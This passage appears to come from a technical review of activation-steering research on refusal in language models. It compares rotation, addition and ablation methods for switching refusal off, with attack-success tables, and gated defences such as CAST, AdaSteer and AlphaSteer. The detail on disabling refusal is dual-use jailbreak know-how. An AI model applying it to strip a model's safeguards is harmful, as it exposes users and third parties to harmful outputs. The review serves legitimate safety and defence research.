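| Averages with opposite signs | 74.0% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| All | 30.8% | 54.8% | 27.9% |
| Second half | 3.8% | 0% | 24.0% |
| First half | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
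| Random half | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |

When all layers were steered, the models almost never refused, but many replies were too broken to count as harmful answers. The comparison somewhat favours the selected layers, because the researchers picked the offset that worked best for those layers and used it for every row. The gaps are still large enough to suggest that refusal depends on particular layers and that steering the others mainly damages the text.

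The sign test is a rough guide because it detects a separation between the groups only when zero falls between their averages. In the running example, the averages along d are 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. Both are positive, so Selective Steering would skip this layer, although the direction separates the groups well.

### Does angular steering change the length?

Dang and Ngo give another reason for replacing the target angle. They argue that Vu and Nguyen's formula fails to preserve the length of activations, and that the resulting distortion breaks the text small models generate. Their proof considers a target of 0 degrees, which they take to mean that nothing should change. They correctly show that the formula returns the original vector only if the vector's component in the plane already points along b₁. They conclude from this that the length must have changed.

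The conclusion does not follow, because two different vectors can have the same length. The example is a counterexample: a target of 0 degrees turns (2, 3, 6) into (3.61, 0, 6), a different vector, and both have length 7. Zero here is a destination, not an amount of turning. Pythagoras settles the general case. The part outside the plane, h_Q, is at right angles to the part inside, so

‖h′‖² = ‖h_Q‖² + ‖h_P‖²(cos² θ + sin² θ) = ‖h_Q‖² + ‖h_P‖² = ‖h‖²

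The mask does not change the activation's length either, since it either applies the rotation or leaves the activation alone. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues, 2026) also lists angular steering among the rotations that preserve length exactly. Its method learns which part of activation space to rotate, and how, instead of building a plane from a refusal direction.

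Dang and Ngo support their claim with an experiment that restricted both formulas to the selected layers and gave them the same angle. In Qwen 2.5 3B, their own formula had an attack success rate of 84.6% and Vu and Nguyen's had 0%. This result is not decisive, because the same angle specifies a final position in one formula and an amount of rotation in the other, so the two put activations in different places. Dang and Ngo had also chosen the angle to suit their own formula. When each method used its best angle in the main experiments, adaptive angular steering came within nine points of Selective Steering on six of eight models, even though it steered every layer. A change in activation length cannot explain the remaining gap, because the length does not change. The choice of layers is a more likely explanation.

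### Rotating towards the direction itself

Spherical steering uses no fixed plane. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, turn each activation along the shortest arc towards the desired direction and then restore its length. A number t between 0 and 1 sets how much of the arc to cover. If φ is the angle between the activation and d, the new direction is

[sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] × (h / ‖h‖) + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] × d

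For (2, 3, 6), φ is 73 degrees. Rotating halfway (t = 0.5) gives (5.61, 1.87, 3.74), which still has length 7. Rotating all the way (t = 1) gives (7, 0, 0). The refusal component can grow to the vector's full length, but the other components shrink as it does.

A gate calculates t for each token from s, the cosine between the activation and d. Its measure of how far the activation points away from d simplifies to −tanh(κs), where κ controls how sharply the measure responds to s. The gate does nothing when the measure is below a threshold, and above it t grows with the measure. This is nearly the reverse of the adaptive mask in angular steering, because activations that point away from the target receive the most steering.

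In Llama 3.1 8B, spherical steering raised average multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 53.2%, compared with 40.5% for contrastive activation addition. It also raised the score for open-ended answers, which combines truth and informativeness, from 48.2% to 54.6%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition improved the multiple-choice score but lowered the open-ended score from 74.4% to 68.0%, while spherical steering raised the open-ended score to 77.8%.

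This kind of gate makes sense for truthfulness, since a model should be truthful with everyone. If the target were refusal, the gate would steer ordinary harmless requests most strongly, as SCAV's rule does when it has no separate test for harm.

### What the length is good for

Rotation methods assume that an activation's direction carries the concept and that preserving its length keeps the text fluent. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested these assumptions separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment.

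They trained three probes for each model and dataset: one on whole activations, one on activations scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the sentiment probe scored 92.5% on whole activations and 92.4% on scaled ones. Probes trained on length alone scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. These results support the first assumption well for these concepts.

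To test the second, the researchers rotated each activation until its cosine with the concept direction reached a set target, then multiplied its length by a factor. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, so 1 means no change. The task columns give the average change in how often the model behaved as intended.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, length kept | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task change, length kept | Task change, 20% longer |
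|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 points | +7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 points | +4.8 points |

At the strongest setting, making the vector 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the task, so keeping the length fixed is not always the safest choice. But perplexity was still 84 times the normal level, so the text was ruined. The weaker target of 0.3 gave a larger task gain with little damage to the text, which makes steering less a better solution than lengthening the vector.

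Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when an activation's length is fixed, steering it strongly in one direction leaves too little room for everything else. The geometry is consistent with this. Bringing (2, 3, 6) to a cosine of 0.7 with d by addition gives (6.58, 3, 6), while doing so by a rotation that keeps the length gives (4.90, 2.24, 4.47). Both results point in the same direction, but the rotation cuts the other two entries by a quarter. In the researchers' tests on real models, addition damaged fluency and exam accuracy much less than rotation did at high strengths.

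The effects of steering evidently depend on how the change varies from token to token, as well as on activation length. Adding the same vector to every token's activation gave nearly the same results whether or not each activation's original length was then restored. Turning every activation by the same angle towards the steering direction also preserves length, but it raised perplexity far more than addition did at high strengths.

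It is unclear how far this applies to angular steering of refusal. The study did not test refusal, and it edited the residual stream at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model. Angular steering edits normalised copies of the residual stream at every layer. It rotates the activation within a fixed plane and leaves the rest at full size, so a longer vector may be less necessary.

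## Which way of setting the strength works best?

The methods differ in what the operator sets and how they change the activation. The table applies each method to the running example, h = (2, 3, 6), with the settings from earlier sections.

| Method | What the operator sets | Range | Does it adapt to the prompt? | Does the length change? | Result for (2, 3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Coefficient | Unlimited | No | Yes | (5, 3, 6) with a coefficient of 3 |
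| Adding the raw mean difference | Nothing | – | No | Yes | (6, 3, 6) |
| Directional ablation | Nothing | – | Yes | Yes | (0, 3, 6) |
| SCAV | Target probability | 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | (5.06, 3, 6) for a target of 0.99 |
| Angular steering | Target angle | 0 to 360 degrees | Yes | No | (3.61, 0, 6) for a target of 0 degrees |
| Selective Steering | Angle of turn | 0 to 360 degrees | No | No | (3.61, 0, 6) for a turn of −56 degrees |
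| Spherical steering | Share of the arc | 0 to 1 | Yes, with its gate | No | (5.61, 1.87, 3.74) for half the arc |

Representation engineering belongs with activation addition, because Vu and Nguyen count it among the methods that scale a direction by a hand-tuned coefficient.

The settings in the table are not equally strong, so the last column is not a fair ranking of the methods. To compare them fairly, researchers have to tune each method first, then compare both the effect on refusal and the damage to the model. Published tests have done this with mixed success.

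### Why one coefficient means different things at different layers

The effect of adding a steering vector depends on the added vector's length relative to the activation's, because attention and the MLP receive a normalised copy of the activation. An activation ten times as long needs a coefficient ten times as large to turn by the same angle.

In real models the length changes a lot with depth. Dang and Ngo plotted it for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and found that it grew rapidly in the early layers, stayed fairly level in the middle and rose steeply again near the output. The length was similar for harmful and harmless requests throughout, so a coefficient that suits one group at a given layer should roughly suit the other.

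Steering at several layers also makes the strength harder to set. An added vector stays in the residual stream, so adding 3 at each of ten layers leaves a total of 30, plus whatever the layers do in response. If each of 32 layers has its own coefficient and the operator considers five values for each, there are about 2 × 10²² combinations, whereas angular steering has 36 settings at intervals of 10 degrees. Nobody searches all the combinations for addition, but this is why Vu and Nguyen found addition slower and harder to tune.

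Measuring the coefficient in multiples of the raw mean difference at each layer partly solves this problem. If all the activations at a layer are ten times as long, the difference between the two groups' averages is ten times as long too, so a coefficient of 1 always adds exactly that difference. This corrects for differences in scale between layers but not for differences between prompts, since the multiple needed to cause a refusal varied widely between datasets in Bodin and colleagues' tests.

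The effect of a steering angle varies by layer, even though the range of angles is the same at every layer. At layers where the activations for harmful and harmless requests still overlap, no angle corresponds to refusal, and steering there mainly risks damaging the generated text.

### What happens as the strength rises

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out theoretically how a model's output should change with the coefficient. They used a much simplified model in which each context has its own vector and a single matrix turns that vector into scores for the next token. They assumed the model has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly and the steering vector is a difference in means.

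Adding α times this vector multiplies the probability of each token z by a factor that depends on the token, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after the positive prompts minus its average after the negative ones. It is high for tokens typical of the target behaviour.

Suppose a reply can open in three ways: with compliance (M = −2), with a hesitant refusal (M = 1) or with a flat refusal (M = 2). These numbers are invented, but they show what the formula predicts for a request that the model would normally answer:

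| Coefficient | Compliance | Hesitant refusal | Flat refusal | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 5% | 35% |
| 1 | 28% | 56% | 17% | 72% |
| 2 | 1% | 54% | 44% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 100% |

As the coefficient grows, the hesitant refusal becomes more likely and then less likely. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the whole distribution, and that average rises with the coefficient. Most tokens therefore peak and then decline. Only those with the highest M keep gaining, and at high strengths they take up nearly all the probability. The total probability of the target behaviour follows an S-shaped curve.

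The theory also predicts that the model's average loss on ordinary text (its cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity) rises with the square of the coefficient when the coefficient is small, so halving it cuts the damage to about a quarter. A small coefficient therefore does little damage, but on the flat early part of the S-curve it may also have little steering effect.

At very large coefficients the damage levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt. Adding 100 along d turns (2, 3, 6) into (102, 3, 6) and (−4, 3, 6) into (96, 3, 6). The two activations were 73 and 121 degrees from d, and now both are about 4 degrees from it. After normalisation, they are nearly identical. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this limit for a standard transformer. The limit depends on the normalisation step, which their simplified model leaves out.

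Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested the predictions on 11 models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, steering towards 12 concepts such as joy, evil, lying and medicine. The rise and fall of individual tokens, the U-shaped damage near zero and the plateau at high strengths all appeared across models and concepts. The S-curve prediction was less reliable. In their appendix, they describe it as true more often than false, with more exceptions when they steered early layers or chose a harder concept such as lying.

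Some of the exceptions came from how the judging model scored the text. For "evil" in a small Gemma model, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of the early rise. Under the original instruction, any related word also counted as a success, even in text that made no sense, so a high point on the curve may represent gibberish.

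None of the 12 concepts was refusal. The closest evidence on refusal is in the appendix to Joad and colleagues' study of 11 kinds of refusal. As they increased the strength, the model refused more of the requests it should turn down, but also more of the requests it should answer.

The formula suggests why. If a reply can only comply or refuse, a fixed vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of refusal for every request. Suppose the model refuses a disguised harmful request 10% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises these rates to 45% and 7%, adding 4 raises them to 86% and 36%, and adding 6 raises them to 98% and 80%. No value of the coefficient makes the model better at telling the two requests apart. Real models may not follow this pattern exactly, but Bodin and colleagues saw the effect in practice when harmless requests that sounded dangerous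 began to draw refusals at a much lower strength than everyday ones did.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, for instance because nearly all the probability falls on a few tokens. Below that point, the operator picks the strength that produces the most target behaviour while keeping the loss on ordinary text under a set limit. For refusal, this limit would miss the main problem, which is refusals of harmless requests, since a polite refusal to help with homework is still fluent. The operator would need a second limit, on such refusals.

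### Tuned addition ties with rotation

Vu and Nguyen compared adaptive angular steering with addition and ablation on six models. They steered at every layer, tuned both the angle and the coefficients, and scored the replies to 104 AdvBench requests. These are the attack success rates according to the HarmBench classifier:

| Model | No steering | Adaptive angular steering | Addition | Ablation |
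|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.9% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% |

Rotation and addition have the same score on every model. Phrase matching also finds no refusals with either method on any model. Under a third judge, Llama Guard 3, their scores differ on two models, by two requests on one and one request on the other. Vu and Nguyen accurately describe rotation's performance as equal or better, but the table gives almost no evidence that rotation has a stronger effect.

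The ties are suspiciously exact. For this comparison, Vu and Nguyen ran every method in the plane that contains the token's own activation and the refusal direction, instead of the fixed plane that defines angular steering. In that plane, addition amounts to a rotation, but the coefficient needed for a given angle differs from token to token. For example, bringing (2, 3, 6) to 45 degrees from d takes a coefficient of 4.7, while (−4, 3, 6) takes 10.7. If each layer uses one coefficient for all tokens, addition should leave them at a range of angles, and at least a few replies should differ. The code may have applied addition as a rotation to a tuned angle.

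The case for angular steering therefore rests on easier tuning and steadier text. To measure steadiness, Vu and Nguyen recorded the perplexity of the output at angles all around the circle. The table gives the average over the circle and the average jump from one angle to the next:

| Model | Average, fixed plane | Average, token's own plane | Jump, fixed plane | Jump, token's own plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
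| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0.12 | 6.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1 | 4.8 | 0.06 | 2.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 3.7 | 0.89 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 15.3 | 0.82 | 12.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 8.3 | 0.02 | 4.84 |

A small error in the angle changes the text very little in the fixed plane, but can turn fluent text into nonsense in the token's own plane. The average is lower in the fixed plane for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, and the jumps are smaller for that model too.

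These figures compare rotation in two planes. They don't include the perplexity of addition at its tuned coefficients, which may well correspond to angles where perplexity is low. Rotation also matched addition's effect in one plane, the token's own, but kept perplexity steady in the other, the fixed plane. The difference matters for a model like Gemma 2 9B, which responded least in the fixed plane.

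### The same baseline twice

Dang and Ngo ran a larger comparison to test their own method, Selective Steering. They used eight models and 104 AdvBench requests, and reported each method at its best setting. The attack success rates are again from the HarmBench classifier:

| Model | Addition | Standard angular | Adaptive angular | Selective Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.2% | 70.2% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 54.8% |
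| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 85.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% | 77.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.5% | 13.5% | 39.4% | 74.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 51.0% | 51.0% | 70.2% | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 74.0% | 82.7% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 67.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |

Addition and standard angular steering have identical scores on all eight models. They also match on the table's three other measures, two more judges and a phrase list. Two different methods would not agree on all four measures by chance, so the two can't serve as independent baselines. On the exams, they differ on only two of the eight models.

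The paper's headline claim is that Selective Steering succeeds 5.5 times as often as earlier methods. That figure comes from comparing it with standard angular steering on one model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its success rate on that model is 1.9 times that of adaptive angular steering, and the two methods tie on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With 104 requests, a rate near 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so only the gaps on the two smaller Qwen models are clearly larger than chance would explain.

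The ranking also depends on the judge. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the replies of Qwen 2.5 7B, addition came first with 90.4%, ahead of adaptive angular steering with 87.5% and Selective Steering with 81.7%. On both Gemma models, HarmBench scored addition at 0%, while PolyGuard, another safety classifier, scored it at 100%. In these replies, 97–98% of the four-word sequences repeated earlier ones in the same reply. Dang and Ngo checked PolyGuard's labels by hand and found that it tends to flag broken text as unsafe.

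The standard and adaptive versions of angular steering use the same rotation, but the adaptive version does not change activations that point away from refusal. On Gemma, this restriction raised the success rate from 0% to 74.0% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 0% to 67.3% for the larger model. In these tests, the choice of which activations to change mattered more than the formula for changing them.

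Exam scores add a cost to each method. The averages below cover five shortened exams, with every method at the setting that removed refusal best:

| Model | No steering | Addition | Adaptive angular | Selective Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 50.0% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.4% | 0.2% | 59.8% | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.2% | 62.6% | 68.4% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
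| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 0.2% | 20.0% | 58.0% | 59.0% |

Selective Steering and ablation stayed close to the unsteered scores, and the gaps between them are small enough to be noise. With adaptive angular steering, Gemma 2 2B still answered harmful requests fluently enough to count as successes on HarmBench, but its exam average fell by almost two thirds. Only addition scored clearly lower on all four models, though its settings may have been too strong. Dang and Ngo picked the setting with the highest attack success, and an operator who cared about exam scores could have chosen a milder one.

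### Why did ablation do so badly?

In Arditi and colleagues' 2024 tests, ablation cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate to 1%. In Vu and Nguyen's test, ablation did not change Llama 3.1 8B's scores on any of the three measures, and 92.3% of replies still contained refusal phrases. Dang and Ngo found a modest effect on the same model, with refusal phrases still in 52.9% of replies.

The choice of direction may explain part of the gap. The 2024 team chose the candidate direction whose removal lowered refusal most, while both later papers used the one most similar to the other candidates.

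Where the edit is made may matter too. The 2024 team removed the direction from the residual stream, whereas the later papers computed their directions from normalised copies of it. Each normalisation step multiplies the entries by its own learned weights, so a direction computed from one layer's copy may not align with the refusal signal in another's.

Vu and Nguyen offer a geometric reason why ablation might be weaker than subtraction or rotation. In their plots, harmless requests lie on the negative side of the refusal direction. Suppose the average position along that direction were 3 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones. Ablation would move a harmful request to 0, halfway between the groups, while subtraction or rotation could move it all the way across. This would make ablation weaker in general, so it doesn't explain why ablation worked so well in 2024 unless the older models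 had a different geometry.

Ablation also has no settings to tune, while the other methods had many. Picking the best of 36 angles on the same 104 requests gives a method a small advantage, which could account for a few points but not for a gap of 50. None of the tests varies these factors one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

Ablation kept the average exam score within about four points of the unsteered model's on all eight models that Dang and Ngo tested. In this respect, the later results do agree with the 2024 ones.

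### Holding the angle fixed

A cleaner way to compare methods is to make them reach the same angle with the refusal direction, then see which does the least harm. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that preserve length in this way: the shortest-arc rotation that spherical steering also uses, which the paper calls Slerp, and the paper's own method, COAST.

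Many activations share the same length and the same angle with d. Suppose the target for (2, 3, 6) is a cosine of 0.7, which fixes the first entry at 4.90. Slerp gives (4.90, 2.24, 4.47), the closest such point to the original. Another valid point, (4.90, 3.00, 4.00), leaves the second entry untouched but changes the third more. If the model relies heavily on something in the second entry, this other point may be the better choice.

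COAST measures that reliance from ordinary activations. Scaling the original activation h and the steered one x to length 1, it looks for the x that minimises

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of the products of every pair of entries, taken over 100,000 tokens of reference text. A change costs more in directions where activations are usually large. In the example, suppose changes to the second entry cost four times as much as changes to the third. On the original scale, the damage is then about 4.7 for Slerp's point and 4.0 for the alternative. With equal costs it would be 2.9 and 4.0, and Slerp would win. Nguyen and colleagues prove that Slerp is the best solution whenever all directions at right angles to d cost the same.

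They ran both methods on four models at angles from 0 to 180 degrees and averaged the results over the whole range:

| Model | Attack success, Slerp | Attack success, COAST | Exam accuracy, Slerp | Exam accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

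The two perform almost identically. The largest gap is two points of attack success on one model, and perplexity differs by at most about 0.1. Averaging over all angles may hide a difference at the few that matter, since many angles leave refusal in place. Still, once the angle is the same, choosing more carefully among the activations at that angle seems to help little. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that their solver sometimes overshoots when objective values are nearly equal in all directions, which would explain why Slerp occasionally does better.

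Their damage formula may be more useful than their method. In Qwen 2.5 14B, they applied addition and COAST at various strengths and compared the calculated damage with accuracy on six exams. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on every exam. An operator could estimate the harm to accuracy from activations, without rerunning the exams at each setting. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because stronger steering raises the damage and lowers accuracy whatever the formula. The evidence also comes from only one model.

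The paper also reports that COAST outperformed angular steering by up to 30 points in attack success and addition by up to 20 points in accuracy. The comparison with angular steering is uneven because COAST used a separate refusal direction at each place where it intervened, while angular steering kept its single direction for the whole model. The gap may therefore reflect the directions as much as the method of steering.

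Gemma 2 9B appears in all three papers, which makes it possible to check how far their baselines agree. These are the attack success rates according to HarmBench:

| Source | Addition | Angular steering |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and Nguyen | 62.5% | 62.5% (adaptive, in the token's own plane) |
| Dang and Ngo | 0% | 0% (standard), 67.3% (adaptive) |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 30–40%, with a 10–20% loss of exam performance | under 10% |

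All three groups computed their directions from AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and used the same classifier. Yet their results for addition range from complete failure to success on most requests. Tuning and implementation evidently matter more than which method is used, and a paper's result for a rival method is weak evidence of how well that method could do.

### Switching refusal off is a poor test of a defence

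Both head-to-head tables on refusal, Vu and Nguyen's and Dang and Ngo's, measure how well each method switches refusal off, as does the comparison between Slerp and COAST. A high score means that the model answered harmful requests, which a defence should prevent, so the rankings are weak evidence about which method would defend best.

We can learn little about strengthening refusal from these requests, because the unsteered models already refused most of them. None of the three comparisons includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A method that removes refusal cleanly could still make a model refuse far too many of these harmless requests when used to strengthen refusal.

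Some findings should hold whether the operator steers toward refusal or away from it. The coefficient will still depend on the layer, and a large enough push will still break the text. But the adaptive mask, which made angular steering work on the Gemma models, would do nothing against a jailbreak that has pushed the activation away from refusal.

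## How can steering act only on harmful requests?

Steering every request towards refusal can stop jailbreaks, but it also interferes with normal use. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a fixed refusal vector to Llama 3.1 8B in *AlphaSteer*, the model resisted every attack in a test of seven kinds of jailbreak, but the share of safe XSTest questions it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the same treatment cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 96% to 1%.

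Most remedies multiply the push by a gate. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the general form as

h′ = h + α g(h) v

This is activation addition of a vector v, multiplied by a gate g(h) between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation h. An ideal gate is 1 for every harmful request and 0 for everything else. If the gate is 0 for a disguised harmful request, the model is no safer than it would be without steering, and if it is 1 for a harmless request, the model is as prone to over-refusal as it would be without the gate.

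### A switch set by the prompt

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, uses one vector to decide whether to steer and another to do the steering. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, call the first a condition vector, c, and add the refusal vector v only when the activation meets the condition:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) αv

Here, proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine between that part and h. The function f is 1 if the cosine is above a threshold in some layers, or below it in others, and 0 otherwise.

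Suppose c is (1, 0, 0) and the system steers when the cosine is above 0.4. In the running example, the cosine is 0.60 for the average harmful request, (5, 3, 6), and 0.15 for the average harmless one, (1, 3, 6), so the gate separates them. But the formula measures the angle between a vector and its own projection, which is never more than 90 degrees, so it ignores whether the vector points toward c or away from it. A request at (−4, 3, 6), which points away from harm, has a cosine of 0.51 and would also trigger steering. This doesn't matter if real activations all fall on the same side of c, but the formula doesn't ensure that they do.

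To build c, the researchers had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts across the 45 categories of Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. They paired these with everyday Alpaca instructions, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the principal component. They then searched for the layer, threshold and side of the threshold that best separated the two groups. The system checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets it, the system adds v at every later token.

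They tested seven models on 450 new Sorry-Bench requests and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table gives refusal rates without steering, with a constant push and with CAST:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% → 100% → 90.7% | 0% → 96.4% → 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% → 77.1% → 69.8% | 0.6% → 46.0% → 1.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% → 93.3% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 89.6% → 6.0% |
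| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% → 99.3% → 88.2% | 0.2% → 94.8% → 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% → 98.0% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 91.8% → 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% → 99.1% → 83.3% | 2.4% → 98.6% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% → 84.4% → 86.7% | 3.0% → 80.6% → 3.2% |

CAST removed nearly all the over-refusal that constant steering had caused. In six of the models, the refusal rate on harmful requests was also 7 to 16 points lower than with constant steering, presumably because the gate failed to detect some of those requests.

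This is an easy test for a gate. The harmful requests were mostly plain, and the harmless ones were everyday instructions. The training prompts came from the same two sources, so a gate could score well by learning to tell Sorry-Bench's style from Alpaca's. Later results make this more plausible. Sheng and colleagues found that CAST misclassified maths problems as harmful and left three models unable to solve any.

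The threshold also has to be tuned separately for each model. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

CAST can also target narrower subjects. Lee, Padhi and colleagues built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, crime planning and health advice. An operator can combine these into rules, such as refusing anything that is hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen subject, which would suit a health assistant. Reversal worked better for subjects that differ clearly from other subjects, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

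### One measurement for harm, another for refusal

A switch treats a request that barely passes the threshold the same as one that passes it easily. AdaSteer, which Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AdaSteer*, has no switch. It calculates two coefficients for each request:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

λ_r = w_r × (position along the rejection direction) + b_r

λ_c = w_c × (position along the harmfulness direction) + b_c

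The rejection direction is the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused, minus the average on harmful requests that it answered. Both groups of requests are harmful, so the difference should reflect refusal more than harm. The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmless and harmful requests that the model answered. Despite its name, it points towards the harmless ones.

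To fit the first line, the researchers took harmful requests that a model had answered and pushed each one towards refusal until the model refused. The strength of the push needed grew roughly linearly with the request's starting distance from refusal. For the second line, they took harmless requests from OR-Bench that the model had wrongly refused and measured how strongly they had to push each one away from refusal to get an answer. They made final adjustments using a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test data.

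λ_r alone would have the same flaw as SCAV's rule, because many harmless requests also lie far from refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, λ_r averaged 0.08 for both harmless XSTest questions and jailbreaks made with GCG, which searches for strings of characters. The second coefficient averaged 0.01 for the GCG jailbreaks and 0.32 for the XSTest questions, so the harmless questions received a counter-push that cancelled the push towards refusal.

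The paper's formula for v_c projects the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction, so v_c is a multiple of v_r. In effect, AdaSteer takes two measurements and combines them into a single push along the rejection direction. This is close to the arrangement suggested by the separate harm signal.

The researchers tested it on seven kinds of jailbreak, including role-play, encrypted requests and requests in rarely used languages. The harmless requests came from XSTest and OKTest, a similar set. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers to everyday instructions with the original model's, so a score of 50% means equal quality.

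| Model | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 91.9% | 94.4% → 97.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4% → 91.7% | 95.0% → 91.1% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 85.9% | 86.3% → 92.8% | 48.3% |

The 38.1% for unsteered Llama looks like a slip, since the seven scores behind it average 44.6%. The improvement is large either way.

Without the second term, Llama still resisted 91.6% of jailbreaks but answered only 74.4% of the harmless requests. In Gemma, removing it lowered the share of harmless requests answered by only about three points, so some models depend on the term much more than others.

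That counter-push could make a model more vulnerable to an attack, whereas an on/off gate that misses the attack leaves the model as it was. Llama and Gemma answered more harmless requests with AdaSteer than without steering, so the method can make a model less likely to refuse. It would do the same for a disguised harmful request that reads as harmless. Resistance did fall in one of the 21 combinations of model and attack, from 90% to 86% for GCG on Gemma, though that drop is small enough to be chance.

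### A matrix that cancels harmless activations

AlphaSteer replaces the gate with a matrix Δ, which calculates the whole push from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero when h comes from a harmless request and close to the refusal vector r when h comes from a harmful one. They get the first property from the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of vectors at right angles to all of them.

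Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose every harmless activation is a multiple of (1, 2), so they all lie on one line through the origin. The null space is then the line through (2, −1), because 2×1 − 1×2 = 0. Projecting an activation onto that line takes the matrix

P = ⅕ × [4, −2; −2, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. P sends (1, 2) to (0, 0), and does the same to every other multiple of it. A harmful activation at (3, 1) becomes (2, −1), so part of it survives.

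A second matrix turns what survives into the refusal vector. If r is (1, 0), the combined matrix can be

Δ = [0.4, −0.2; 0, 0]

This sends (3, 1) to (1, 0), which is exactly r, and still sends (1, 2) to (0, 0). It also sends another harmful activation, (4, 3), to (1, 0). The system needs no threshold because the multiplication sets the size of the push.

The same example shows the guarantee's limits. A disguised harmful request at (2, 3) lies closer to the harmless line, so Δ gives it a push of (0.2, 0), a fifth of the intended size. A disguised request on the line gets no push. A harmless request unlike those in the sample might lie at (1, 4), on the other side of the line, and would get a push of (−0.4, 0), away from refusal.

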